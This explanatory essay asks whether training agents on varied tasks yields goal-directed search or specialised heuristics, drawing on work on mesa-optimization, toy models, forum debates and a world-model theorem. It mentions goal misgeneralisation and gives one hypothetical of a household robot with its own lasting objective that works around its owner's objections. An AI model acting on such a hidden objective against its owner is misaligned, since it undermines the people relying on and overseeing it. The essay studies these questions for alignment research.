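# Does training on many different tasks produce general goal pursuit or collections of specialised heuristics?

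## What are the rival pictures of a broadly competent agent?

Developers now often train one neural network on many tasks instead of building a separate system for each. A single network may learn hundreds of household chores or thousands of games, and then handle cases that were not in its training. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *training distribution* is the set of tasks and situations that developers train it on, along with how often each occurs. The *breadth* of that distribution is how varied it is. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about how breadth affects an agent's inner workings.

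One side holds that as tasks grow more varied, stored rules of thumb are no longer enough, and only flexible search towards a goal can cover them all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential version of this argument, and the forum post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* uses similar reasoning to defend the picture of an agent with a single fixed objective. The other side holds that a large stock of reusable skills can produce the same competence without an overall objective directing them.

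### How training shapes a policy

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. When the network controls an agent, its *policy* is the mapping from what the agent observes to the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the weights until the policy scores well on some measure.

In reinforcement learning the measure is reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formulation: an environment has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule T(s′|s, a) for the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that attaches a number to each step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

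π* = argmax over π of E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ]

Imitation learning needs no reward. People demonstrate the task, and training raises the probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's action, a. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) write this as maximising the expected value of log π(a | o, ℓ) for a robot that follows instructions in ordinary language, where o is the robot's camera images and joint readings and ℓ is the instruction.

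Both measures depend only on an agent's actions, so a network could earn the same score with a huge table of responses or with an internal planner. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer under this definition because its designer did the searching.

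### A robot in one kitchen, then in thousands

Suppose developers train a household robot to put dirty dishes in the sink, first in one kitchen and later in thousands. This is close to current practice. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 floor plans, copied from real American homes, with 50 styles of fittings, appliances and textures to create 2,500 simulated kitchens for robot training.

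A *heuristic* is a learned rule that ties a kind of situation to a response without comparing outcomes when acting. In the single kitchen, "when holding a plate at the table, roll two metres forward and turn left" works every time because the sink never moves, but the rule fails in most of the other kitchens. "When holding a plate, head for the nearest basin" still works there, and it is also a heuristic. Broader training may therefore produce better heuristics without producing general goal pursuit, and much of the dispute is about this possibility.

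A *skill* is a learned piece of behaviour that an agent reuses in many tasks, such as a grip used both to clear dirty plates and to lay clean ones. Nasiriany and colleagues build their 365 household tasks from eight basic skills, including pick-and-place, opening drawers, turning knobs and moving around the room. Of these tasks, 65 need a single skill and 300 need several in sequence, with a few involving 15 or more subtasks.

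*Search* means comparing candidate actions or plans by their predicted results while acting. The predictions can come from a *world model*, a representation that predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts. An agent can also use a world model without search. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that in the robot system π0.7, a small second network generates pictures at run time of how the scene should look after the next step, and the main network uses them to guide its actions. This isn't search, because the system pictures one desirable next step rather than comparing several possible futures.

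A *goal-conditioned agent* receives a goal as an input and acts to achieve it, whatever it is. A *lasting objective* is a single goal that an agent keeps across contexts and that governs the rest of its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that searches for actions that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Programmers never write down this internal objective, so it may differ from the measure used in training.

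With these terms, three quite different machines could stand behind the same tidy kitchen.

The robot may be a collection of heuristics. Seeing a plate triggers a grasp, and seeing the basin while its gripper is full triggers a move to the basin. The collection can be large and subtle, and the day's instruction can be one of its triggers. On this picture, the rules together produce a clean kitchen without anything inside the robot representing that outcome.

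The robot may instead search for a plan to meet a goal that its owner gives it each morning, with each new goal completely replacing the last. The owner might ask for the dishes to go in the sink one day and for a table laid for six the next. The robot predicts the results of several plans and carries out the one that best fits the day's goal. If a chair blocks the way, it compares moving the chair with going round it, even if no training kitchen ever had a chair there.

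Alternatively, training may have given the robot a lasting objective, such as bare counters. It would then clear the dishes on Monday because that bares the counters. If its owner asked it on Tuesday to set out ingredients for a cake, it would comply only if doing so led to barer counters in the long run.

Working robots do not fit neatly under one of these descriptions. The robot of Black and colleagues is goal-conditioned. It takes a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", predicts a subtask such as "pick up the cup", and then predicts arm movements from the subtask and the camera images. One network learned both predictions from recorded examples. The procedure has no explicit step that compares alternative plans by their predicted results, though the design does not rule out such a comparison inside the network. An agent may also search only some of the time. The forum post *Some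 Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* points out that people plan a trip from London to Edinburgh but otherwise run mostly on habit, with no global objective that they optimise over a lifetime. If capable machines work the same way, they will often search but may have no lasting objectives.

### Why the difference matters

All three robots might clear the dishes equally well in the training kitchens, so a developer who looks only at the scores could not tell them apart. They would behave differently in a house where the sink is full of laundry. The bundle of heuristics would drop the plates on the laundry. The searcher, told to get the dishes ready for washing, would find a tub. The robot whose objective is bare counters may skilfully sweep everything into the bin and try to get around the owner's objections. A developer can forecast the bundle's behaviour from its past behaviour,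 but forecasting the other two requires knowing their goals. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about an agent whose abilities carry over to new situations while its objective does not match the intended one. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports it even in agents trained on varied, automatically generated game levels. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to make objectives coherent, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

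### Three claims under one slogan

The claim that breadth forces goal pursuit can mean that a broadly trained agent adapts to new situations, that it can pursue any goal it is given, or that it has one lasting objective of its own. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for the next.

Adaptation has the best support. Black and colleagues trained versions of their robot on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested each version in mock homes absent from that data. They held the number of distinct training samples constant, so more locations did not mean more data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control whose training data included the test homes. In September 2026 the company Figure published a similar result for its humanoid robots. According to Market Business News' *Physical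 AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review.

Neither result shows that a robot can pursue whatever goal it is given. Black and colleagues measured the effect of adding locations mainly on four familiar chores, and Figure tested three, with a fixed version of its system for each. A robot with enough "nearest basin" rules could in principle pass such tests.

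Testing the claim about arbitrary goals requires changing the goal. Nasiriany and colleagues trained four robot models on 300 tasks, then tested them on 16 multi-step tasks that were not in the training data, in kitchens from the training collection. The best model succeeded in 4.4% of attempts. But it succeeded in only 9.6% of attempts at multi-step tasks it had trained on, compared with 43% at single-skill tasks, so much of the failure comes from difficulty carrying out long tasks and only part from the novelty of the goal.

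Success with a new goal is also hard to interpret. The π0.7 robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it step by step, but failed without coaching. Its developers at Physical Intelligence found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some footage from a public dataset. The Decoder found that this footage showed a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is structurally very close to the test. *π0.7* (2026) acknowledges that the model may mostly be "remixing" familiar behaviours, but argues that such remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. That reply is fair for practical purposes, but it doesn't settle whether the model relies on search or on a collection of skills, because the skills view predicts that skills will be recombined.

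Even a robot that could achieve any goal its owner named might have no goal of its own. A satellite navigation device can find a route to any address, but it has no destination of its own. Obedience would not rule out a lasting goal either, since a robot that aims to keep the counters bare could follow every instruction for as long as doing so served that goal.

Stable preferences can also arise without this versatility. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape, then offered them unfamiliar pairs. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. These scores describe behaviour, and an agent could rank objects this way with or without search.

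### Breadth of what?

The word "breadth" is also ambiguous, because developers can vary several things independently. Kirk and colleagues describe a varied training distribution using a *context*, a set of parameters drawn at the start of each attempt and fixed until it ends. The starting state, the observations, the transition rule and the reward can all depend on the context. Other players, human or artificial, are another source of variety. Kirk and colleagues leave them out of their survey, though they note that one could model these players as part of the transition rule.

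| What varies | In the kitchen | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Floor plan, lighting, position of the sink | The physics and the chore |
| Rules of the world | Slippery floors, heavier plates, drawers that open with a push | The floor plan and the chore |
| Goals | Clear the table, lay it, put away the shopping | The kitchen itself |
| Other players | A cook at the stove, a toddler, a second robot | The kitchen and the chore |

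Research programmes differ in what they vary between tasks. *Explore-Go* (2024) notes that in several popular test environments only the starting state changes. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes "task generalisation", where only the reward changes, from "dynamics generalisation", where only the transition rule changes. XLand, a virtual world built by the AI company DeepMind, varies more at once, because each task combines a game with a world and a set of co-players (DeepMind, 2021).

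Varying the worlds under one fixed reward may train something quite different from varying the goals. If the reward in every one of the thousand kitchens is for putting dishes in the sink, the network needs no instruction. Training can build that goal into the weights, either spread across heuristics or as an explicit objective, and the variety of kitchens only makes the network better at achieving it. If the reward changes from day to day and the instruction states the current goal, a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than a compromise among all the goals, so training favours a network that gets its goal from the input. But that input need not be the instruction. If the ingredients are always out on cooking days, the network can learn to infer the goal from them instead.

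A fixed reward also does not determine which goal an agent learns, however many worlds it trains in. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every maze, and adding more mazes with red doors would not separate them. The mazes would have to vary in a way that distinguishes the two goals, for example by including a blue door or a red chair.

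Experiments seldom vary only one thing. In the study by Black and colleagues, the extra homes added new household objects, and the robot also became better at picking out the object named in an instruction, including objects from categories missing from its robot training data. Nasiriany and colleagues varied the number of tasks, pretraining a robot model on either 50 or 300 and then giving it 50 demonstrations of each target task. On multi-step tasks absent from the pretraining data, success was 23.8% after pretraining on 50 tasks and 32.3% after pretraining on 300. On multi-step tasks that both sets contained, it rose only from 26.2% to 28.7%. That fits the idea that varied goals help most with new goals. But each pretraining task came with 100 demonstrations, so the 300-task set also had six times as much data.

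## Why would variety in training favour search over stored heuristics?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes a better option than stored heuristics as tasks grow more varied. They treat the two as ways to do the same job: training can do the work in advance and store the results as heuristics, or the network can do it by searching as it acts. Their 2019 argument is theoretical, and they chose not to include experiments because they expected networks that search to appear mainly among systems more advanced than those of the time.

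To compare the two, Hubinger and colleagues count *bits* of optimisation. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that reaching any given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits, because stopping earlier leaves too many bad policies in the set. Training can supply those bits by tuning the weights, but a network that searches can supply some of them itself each time it acts.

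A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns them would gain nothing from search. In 2019, the best programs for chess, Go and shogi searched a tree of possible moves, using a hand-written search procedure guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally, given realistic limits on computation. They attribute the difference from tic-tac-toe to the variety of positions. A heuristic fixed in training has to work in every position the network may encounter, whereas search only has to find a good move in the current one. Search can adapt to a new position immediately, but changing a heuristic takes further training.

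### A toy model of the trade-off

Suppose an environment consists of N different tasks, and each needs its own policy, with nothing in common between them. Training has P bits of optimisation available, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits of search that the network performs on a task when it acts, and let f(x) be the number of training bits it takes to build a network that can search that well. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics. Because no two tasks share a policy, the tuning splits N ways, while the network can bring all x bits of search to whichever task it faces. Each task therefore benefits from this many bits in total:

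(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of x that makes this sum largest, within the limit f(x) ≤ P.

One extra bit of search takes about f′(x) bits of training, where f′ is the slope of f. Those bits would otherwise have gone into tuning, split evenly across the N tasks. The extra bit of search therefore gives every task one bit and takes away f′(x)/N bits of tuning, which is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each further bit of search takes more training than the last, the best amount of search is where f′(x) = N. That amount rises with N, and this is the whole formal case that variety favours search.

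Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers and don't specify f. If, for illustration, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the slope of f is 2x, so the best amount of search is x = N/2.

| Tasks (N) | Bits of search | Bits of tuning per task | Total per task | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A network trained on 20 tasks runs mostly on heuristics, with a small amount of search, while one trained on 200 tasks uses only search. Beyond 200 tasks, the amount of search stays at 100 bits because that already fills the whole budget.

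The totals fall as the number of tasks grows because variety makes both search and heuristics worse, but it makes heuristics worse faster. The amount of training matters as well. If P rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 while N stays at 200, the best network still has 100 bits of search, but it now also has 4,950 bits of tuning for each task. Lengthening the training run a hundredfold therefore moves the balance back towards heuristics. Since developers usually increase both the variety and the amount of training, the model gives no simple forecast of whether their networks are moving towards search or heuristics.

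The model also has no ceiling on useful performance, though real tasks often do. If 40 bits of tuning were enough to solve each task completely, then 200 tasks with 50 bits each would need no search, just as tic-tac-toe needs none. Hubinger and colleagues say their toy model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

### Tasks that share a policy

This result depends heavily on the requirement that every task needs a completely distinct policy. Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 tasks. If all 1,000 policies are distinct, the best mix in the example is 100 bits of search and no tuning, since tuning alone would give each task only 10 bits. If 20 policies cover all the tasks, with 50 tasks to a policy, tuning is split 20 ways instead of 1,000. The best mix is then the one for N = 20, with 10 bits of search and 495 of tuning, so heuristics are favoured again even though the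 number of tasks hasn't changed.

The network does need a way to match each task to the right policy. If the pairing followed no pattern, storing it would take about 4.3 bits per task (the base-2 logarithm of 20), or about 4,300 bits for the whole list. That is a large share of the 10,000 bits available, but it would still leave about 279 bits for tuning each policy. The pairing takes almost no storage if it follows an obvious cue, such as a basin in view.

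So N in the formula can differ from the number of tasks on a developer's list. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their definition of N is somewhat vague. It is unclear whether N is larger for an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details vary at random, or for one with two quite different kinds of situation, each fairly uniform. They suggest comparing environments that differ in variety at only one level. For the household robot, 2,500 kitchens count as 2,500 if the robot must memorise a route through each, and as one if "head for the nearest basin" works in all of them. The household tasks in RoboCasa365, built from eight basic skills, look closer to the case of shared policies, which is the starting point for theories of skill reuse.

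This makes the argument much less useful in practice. Developers know before training how many tasks they will use, but not how many policies those tasks require, because that depends on which regularities the network can learn. Two developers who train on the same number of tasks could be at opposite ends of the table above.

### What a searcher costs

The formula also treats the effort needed to build a searcher as independent of the number of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. They concede that the two will not be completely independent, but say the model should hold as long as environments differ mainly in how much optimisation they need, rather than in how hard they are to optimise in.

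That condition is doubtful for many environments. To search, a network must know which actions are available, predict where each one leads and judge the results. A chess program has the rules of the game built in and can simulate any move without error. A household robot has to learn to predict how drawers, water and toddlers behave, and its search is only as good as those predictions. If every new task comes with new rules, each one adds to what the searcher must learn. Suppose, in the running example, that this burden grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so that f is x² × N/20. Nothing changes at N = 20, but N now cancels out of the trade-off, so the best amount of search is 10 bits whether there are 20, 100 or 200 tasks. Adding tasks still leaves less tuning for each one, but it no longer favours more search.

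The assumption fits much better when the goals are new but the world is familiar. A robot that has learned how drawers open can use the same knowledge to put cutlery away, find a corkscrew or lock up the knives. Only the goal changes, and a searcher takes the goal as an input. The model therefore supports the claim that variety favours search most clearly when the goals vary and the rules of the world stay the same, which is narrower than the usual summary of the model.

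Hubinger and colleagues add that other players might matter because people often act as optimisers. A network that has to predict them may have to represent how they weigh their options, and it could reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions. This route to search needs only a few complicated people in the training distribution, or text and recordings that people produced, rather than many tasks.

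### Search as a short program

The same work also argues from simplicity. Training procedures tend to favour simpler policies, and a search procedure can be a very compact way to encode a complicated policy. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a list of every turn in a long maze has a high *description length*, meaning that it takes many bits to write down, while a general method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short and does not get longer as the maze grows.

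As an invented example, suppose that the route through a maze has 10,000 junctions with two choices at each, and that a path-finding program takes 2,000 bits. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, so the program is shorter. For a route with 1,000 junctions, the list would be shorter, at 1,000 bits, but lists for ten different mazes of that size would take 10,000 bits in total, and the program would be shorter again. Variety helps the argument but isn't essential to it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a training procedure with a strong enough bias towards short programs might produce a solver for all mazes after training on just one.

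Compression only works if the tasks have something in common. Chess positions differ enormously, but the rules and the aim of the game never change, and tree search guided by heuristics does well in all of them. A network that has to learn labels for random noise is unlikely to gain anything from compression, because the labels have no short description. The need for common structure is in tension with the toy model, where the tasks have no policy in common. Both arguments apply together only where the solutions differ between tasks but follow from the same rules, as in mazes. Where the solutions themselves are similar, a shared heuristic may be even shorter than search.

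In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) defends the compression argument against people who think search is too wasteful for training to favour. He thinks they wrongly imagine a process that generates complete plans, scores them and throws most of them away. A person planning a trip to the grocery store works through the constraints instead. Because her calendar is tight and shops are plentiful, she first finds a free hour and then picks a shop near where she will be then. When she remembers the frozen food, she moves the trip to a time when she will be going straight home.

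According to johnswentworth, this search process is general because it accepts a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan for it. He calls such a process retargetable. For example, a path-finding program looks for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by looking for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. The same program can solve each of these smaller problems with different endpoints. One retargetable procedure that calls itself on smaller problems is more compact than a separate procedure for each problem, so a preference for compactness should favour it.

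Efficient search still needs heuristics, and search would lose its advantage over stored heuristics if every goal required a new set. Wentworth has two answers. First, a general method can generate heuristics as needed. It ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit becomes a rough guide to which corridor to try next. Second, heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. "Find the free hour first" helps a busy person plan meetings, workouts and holidays alike. This second answer supports the idea that a searcher needs few extra resources to handle more goals within one environment, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for more environments.

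Thane Ruthenis, whose argument for a single goal goes further than this, added a point in the comments that Wentworth agreed was important and missing. Agents in the real world often face problems unlike any they have met before, so they cannot have memorised answers or even near-answers. When failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality, whether or not training favours short programs. The pressure would be even stronger on an agent selected for success in entirely unfamiliar environments.

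Oliver Sourbut objected in the same comments that Wentworth's definition of search, "takes in a problem and returns a solution", also covers formulas that compute the best answer directly, without weighing candidates. He would keep the word "search" for processes that propose options and evaluate them. Wentworth's wider definition makes the prediction of general-purpose search easier to believe, but the prediction also rules out less, since a network could fit the definition without comparing the results of alternative plans. A retargetable search procedure, like a satellite navigation device, need not have a lasting objective of its own.

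### Would gradient descent find it?

Both arguments concern finished networks and rely on the assumption that training will arrive at a searcher if one is the best or shortest solution. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect performance and then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. This method can only follow a path on which nearly every step improves performance.

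Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem themselves and call it reachability. A searcher needs several interdependent parts to propose actions, predict their results and compare those results. Much of this machinery may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. If so, the networks most similar to a searcher may perform worse than a good set of heuristics, in which case training will stay with the heuristics. Training can reach a searcher more easily in a larger network, because larger networks can represent more algorithms. Memory that carries intermediate results from one step to the next also makes a searcher easier to reach.

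The running example hides the difficulty, because f(x) = x² allows the network to acquire search in tiny amounts. Suppose instead that the first 2,500 bits of training on the searcher produce nothing usable, so that f(x) = 2,500 + x² for any x above zero. Search then helps only when there are more than 100 tasks, and at that point the best amount of search jumps from 0 bits to 50. A procedure that compared all possible networks would make the jump, but gradient descent would have to use 2,500 bits without any benefit, unless some of the searcher's parts were useful for other reasons along the way. They may well be, since a network that predicts what happens when a drawer opens can use the prediction in a heuristic long before it compares two plans.

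Ivan Vendrov disputes the premise that training favours short programs. The shortest program is often very inefficient to run. For example, a very short program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size. Search therefore doesn't make the network smaller, and it uses processing steps and memory that better heuristics could have used. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers but a penalty on running time to count against them.

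According to johnswentworth, a policy that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so it occupies more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. In comments on his post, Vendrov replied that engineers should then be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred. As he understood the state of the art in 2022, they could shrink one by about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Vendrov added that networks generalise because training favours small weights (technically, a low sum of squared weights), and that small weights are not the same as a short description.

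Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, was not convinced that the two kinds of simplicity diverge. He described unfinished mathematical work in which a network with fewer and smaller independent features sits in a broader region of good solutions, where many nearby settings of the weights perform equally well. Having fewer features seems close to having a shorter description, though he did not claim that the two are identical. He also saw no reason to expect a tenfold reduction in size, because half of the directions in which the weights could vary might make no difference, and those directions need not line up with individual weights that an engineer could delete.

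Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument for the networks of the day, but he eventually agreed that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like path-finding search inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires. He thought recursion would strengthen that reason only in networks that can feed their own results back into themselves. The exchange leaves the compression argument weaker than the toy model did, since nobody could show that a searcher is simple by the measure of simplicity that applies in gradient descent. Ruthenis's point about novelty holds up best, since it does not depend on a preference for short programs.

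### A game that heuristics cannot win

On some tasks, heuristics alone cannot reach every level of performance, however large the network and however long its training, though some sceptics go as far as to claim they can. One example is a small game that uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input produces an output that looks unrelated to the first.

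The game begins with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the end of the string, then replaces the string with its hash. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1. No pattern connects the early moves with the outcome, so there is no basis for a rule of thumb, but a computer can check all 1,024 sequences of moves in an instant.

If the game starts from an empty string, though, a network could still avoid search, because there are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move and a table can hold the right move for each. The stronger version has one player and starts from a random string. With 2²⁵⁶ possible starts, practically every game is new, so a table is useless. A player who chooses letters blindly wins half the time. One who compares both options on the last turn wins 75% of games, because she loses only if both lead to a 0.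 Comparing the four outcomes of the last two turns raises this to about 94%, and comparing the eight outcomes of the last three raises it to over 99%. A stored rule would still win only about 50% of games however long the network trained, unless someone found a weakness in the hash function.

This is the toy model's ideal case for search. Every start needs its own policy, but the rules never change, so one search procedure works for all of them. However, gradient descent would be very unlikely to find that procedure. To look ahead, the network would have to compute the hash exactly, and a hash that is almost right is no better than a guess, so training would have almost no partial success to build on.

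Defenders of heuristics can answer that their claim was about realistic tasks, but they then have to explain what makes a task realistic. Windows on Theory's *Structure vs. Combinatorics in Computational Complexity* (2013) draws a related distinction in computer science. It observes that problems without structure tend to be either very easy or so hard that little improves on trying every possibility. Problems with some structure, often algebraic, usually allow a cleverer method, so they are never extremely hard, though they are seldom extremely easy either. The hash game is an extreme case of a problem without structure. Most kitchens have more structure. Basins are at waist height, plates are near the cupboards, and an action that worked in one house will probably do something similar next door.

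Practical experience with hard problems supports the same conclusion. A problem is NP-hard, roughly speaking, if a fast method for every instance of it would also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Yet Windows on Theory's *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?* (2015) notes that many machine-learning problems are NP-hard and that heuristics solve them all the time. People also routinely solve instances of SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) explains that NP-hardness concerns the worst case and gives no information about the instances people happen to meet. Its title warns against the opposite mistake of concluding from the success of modern solvers that such problems are no longer hard.

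These successes are weaker evidence for stored responses than they appear. In this field, a "heuristic" often means a method without a guarantee, and the leading SAT solvers are search programs. They try values, backtrack when they reach a contradiction, and avoid repeating the same dead end. The structure of real problems reduces the search these solvers need but doesn't eliminate it. Real tasks may therefore reward a mixture, in which heuristics narrow the options to a few and search chooses among them.

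*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post, argues that researchers should look inside current networks for a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, rather than a clean tree search. A chess grandmaster with one second to move, for example, probably relies on heuristics, but she formed them over years of play, often through careful searches when she had more time. A network could likewise use the results of earlier searches without performing a new one, if its training data came from people or programs that searched.

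### The same dispute in biology

Biologists and philosophers have debated a similar question about animals, and Hubinger and colleagues draw on that debate when they compare plants, whose simple responses evolution has tuned directly, with animals whose nervous systems can work out a response to current circumstances. They offer the comparison as an illustration and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It also favours their conclusion for a reason that does not apply to neural networks. Evolution selects DNA, which has to specify a whole brain indirectly, so there is pressure to compress, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

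Kim Sterelny argues in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that a few built-in drives become unwieldy as an animal's range of possible behaviour widens and the links between a need and the right action grow more complicated. The animal then benefits from representing what it wants. Armin Schulz argues in *Efficient Cognition* (2018) that representing goals can be more efficient because an animal can derive many responses from a few goals, whereas an animal that relies on reflexes has to store each response separately and revise each one when conditions change. He accepts that deriving a response takes time and attention, so reflexes remain better for some jobs.

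Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, founders of evolutionary psychology, argue instead that the variety of demands on an animal leads natural selection to produce many specialised mechanisms. Choosing a mate, avoiding poison and recognising relatives have different standards of success, and an animal cannot observe how each choice affects its descendants. A general method would have no usable measure of success and far too many options to explore. Like the toy model, their argument assumes many problems with distinct solutions, but they deny that one searcher could handle them all with a fixed amount of resources.

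An experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) bears on a smaller version of the question. Rats that repeat one action for one food over a long period tend to form a habit and keep responding even after the food has lost its appeal. Kosaki and Dickinson trained some rats on two actions that each earned a different food, and others on a single action that earned one of the foods, while the second food arrived whatever they did. After extended training, the experimenters made one food unattractive. The rats with one action kept working for it, while those with two cut back on the action that produced it. Both groups had received both foods, so variety in the rewards alone does not explain the difference. Having two actions with separate results seems to have mattered. However, two actions are far fewer than a thousand tasks, and an animal can stop working for a food it dislikes without comparing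 whole plans.

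## Does competence at many goals require a model of the world, and would that amount to having a goal?

A network that searches has to predict the results of its actions. If broad competence required a world model anyway, training would already have to produce one of the most demanding parts of a searcher, which would strengthen the argument that variety favours search. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by continually sensing and reacting, without an internal picture of its surroundings.

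In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices contain the information needed to simulate its environment.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the full state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. Each action taken in a given state has a fixed probability P of leading to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of these probabilities with bounded error as a world model. This definition is fairly strict. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing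 a model.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal joins simple goals in sequence, and can include alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a composite goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

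The agent need not be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every composite goal up to depth n, and that it never chooses at random. An observer who sees only its choices can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most:

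|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome that occurs half the time (P = 0.5), the bound works out as follows:

| Depth of goals (n) | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 on a probability is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. But an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 1,001 reveals about as much about its environment as a nearly optimal agent does on goals of depth 101. So even an agent that performs this poorly on very long goals must have accurate information about its environment.

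The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent's choices may be consistent with the event never happening.

### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on what will happen. Suppose a kitchen drawer opens on 70% of pulls and sticks on the rest, and the robot closes it each time it opens. Its owner sets a goal that the robot meets if it raises its left arm and the drawer then opens at most k times in ten pulls, or if it raises its right arm and the drawer then opens more than k times in ten. The robot has to choose an arm before it has pulled the drawer.

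With k = 6, the drawer has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a good agent raises its right arm. With k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it raises its left. An observer who tests each k in turn sees the robot switch at seven and estimates the probability as 7/10. A robot with δ = 0.1 would also have to switch at seven, because at both k = 6 and k = 7 the worse bet's chance of winning is well over 10% lower than the better bet's.

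Ten pulls are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.70 from one of 0.68, since the best agent would switch at seven in both cases. With 1,000 pulls, it would switch at 700 in one case and 680 in the other, which is why the bound tightens with depth. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for returning to the drawer and pulling it and one for the outcome, so the opening movement and ten pulls make a goal of depth 21.

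Richens and colleagues repeat this procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. They state the theorem for agents competent at all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals.

According to Richens and colleagues, the older good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the disorder of its environment must respond to each state in a fixed way. The theorem is often summarised as the claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system, but a controller would count as a "model" in this sense even if it responded the same way to every state. By contrast, an observer can use the probabilities recovered through the 2025 theorem to predict what happens next.

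### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices cannot be used to bound any of the transition probabilities.

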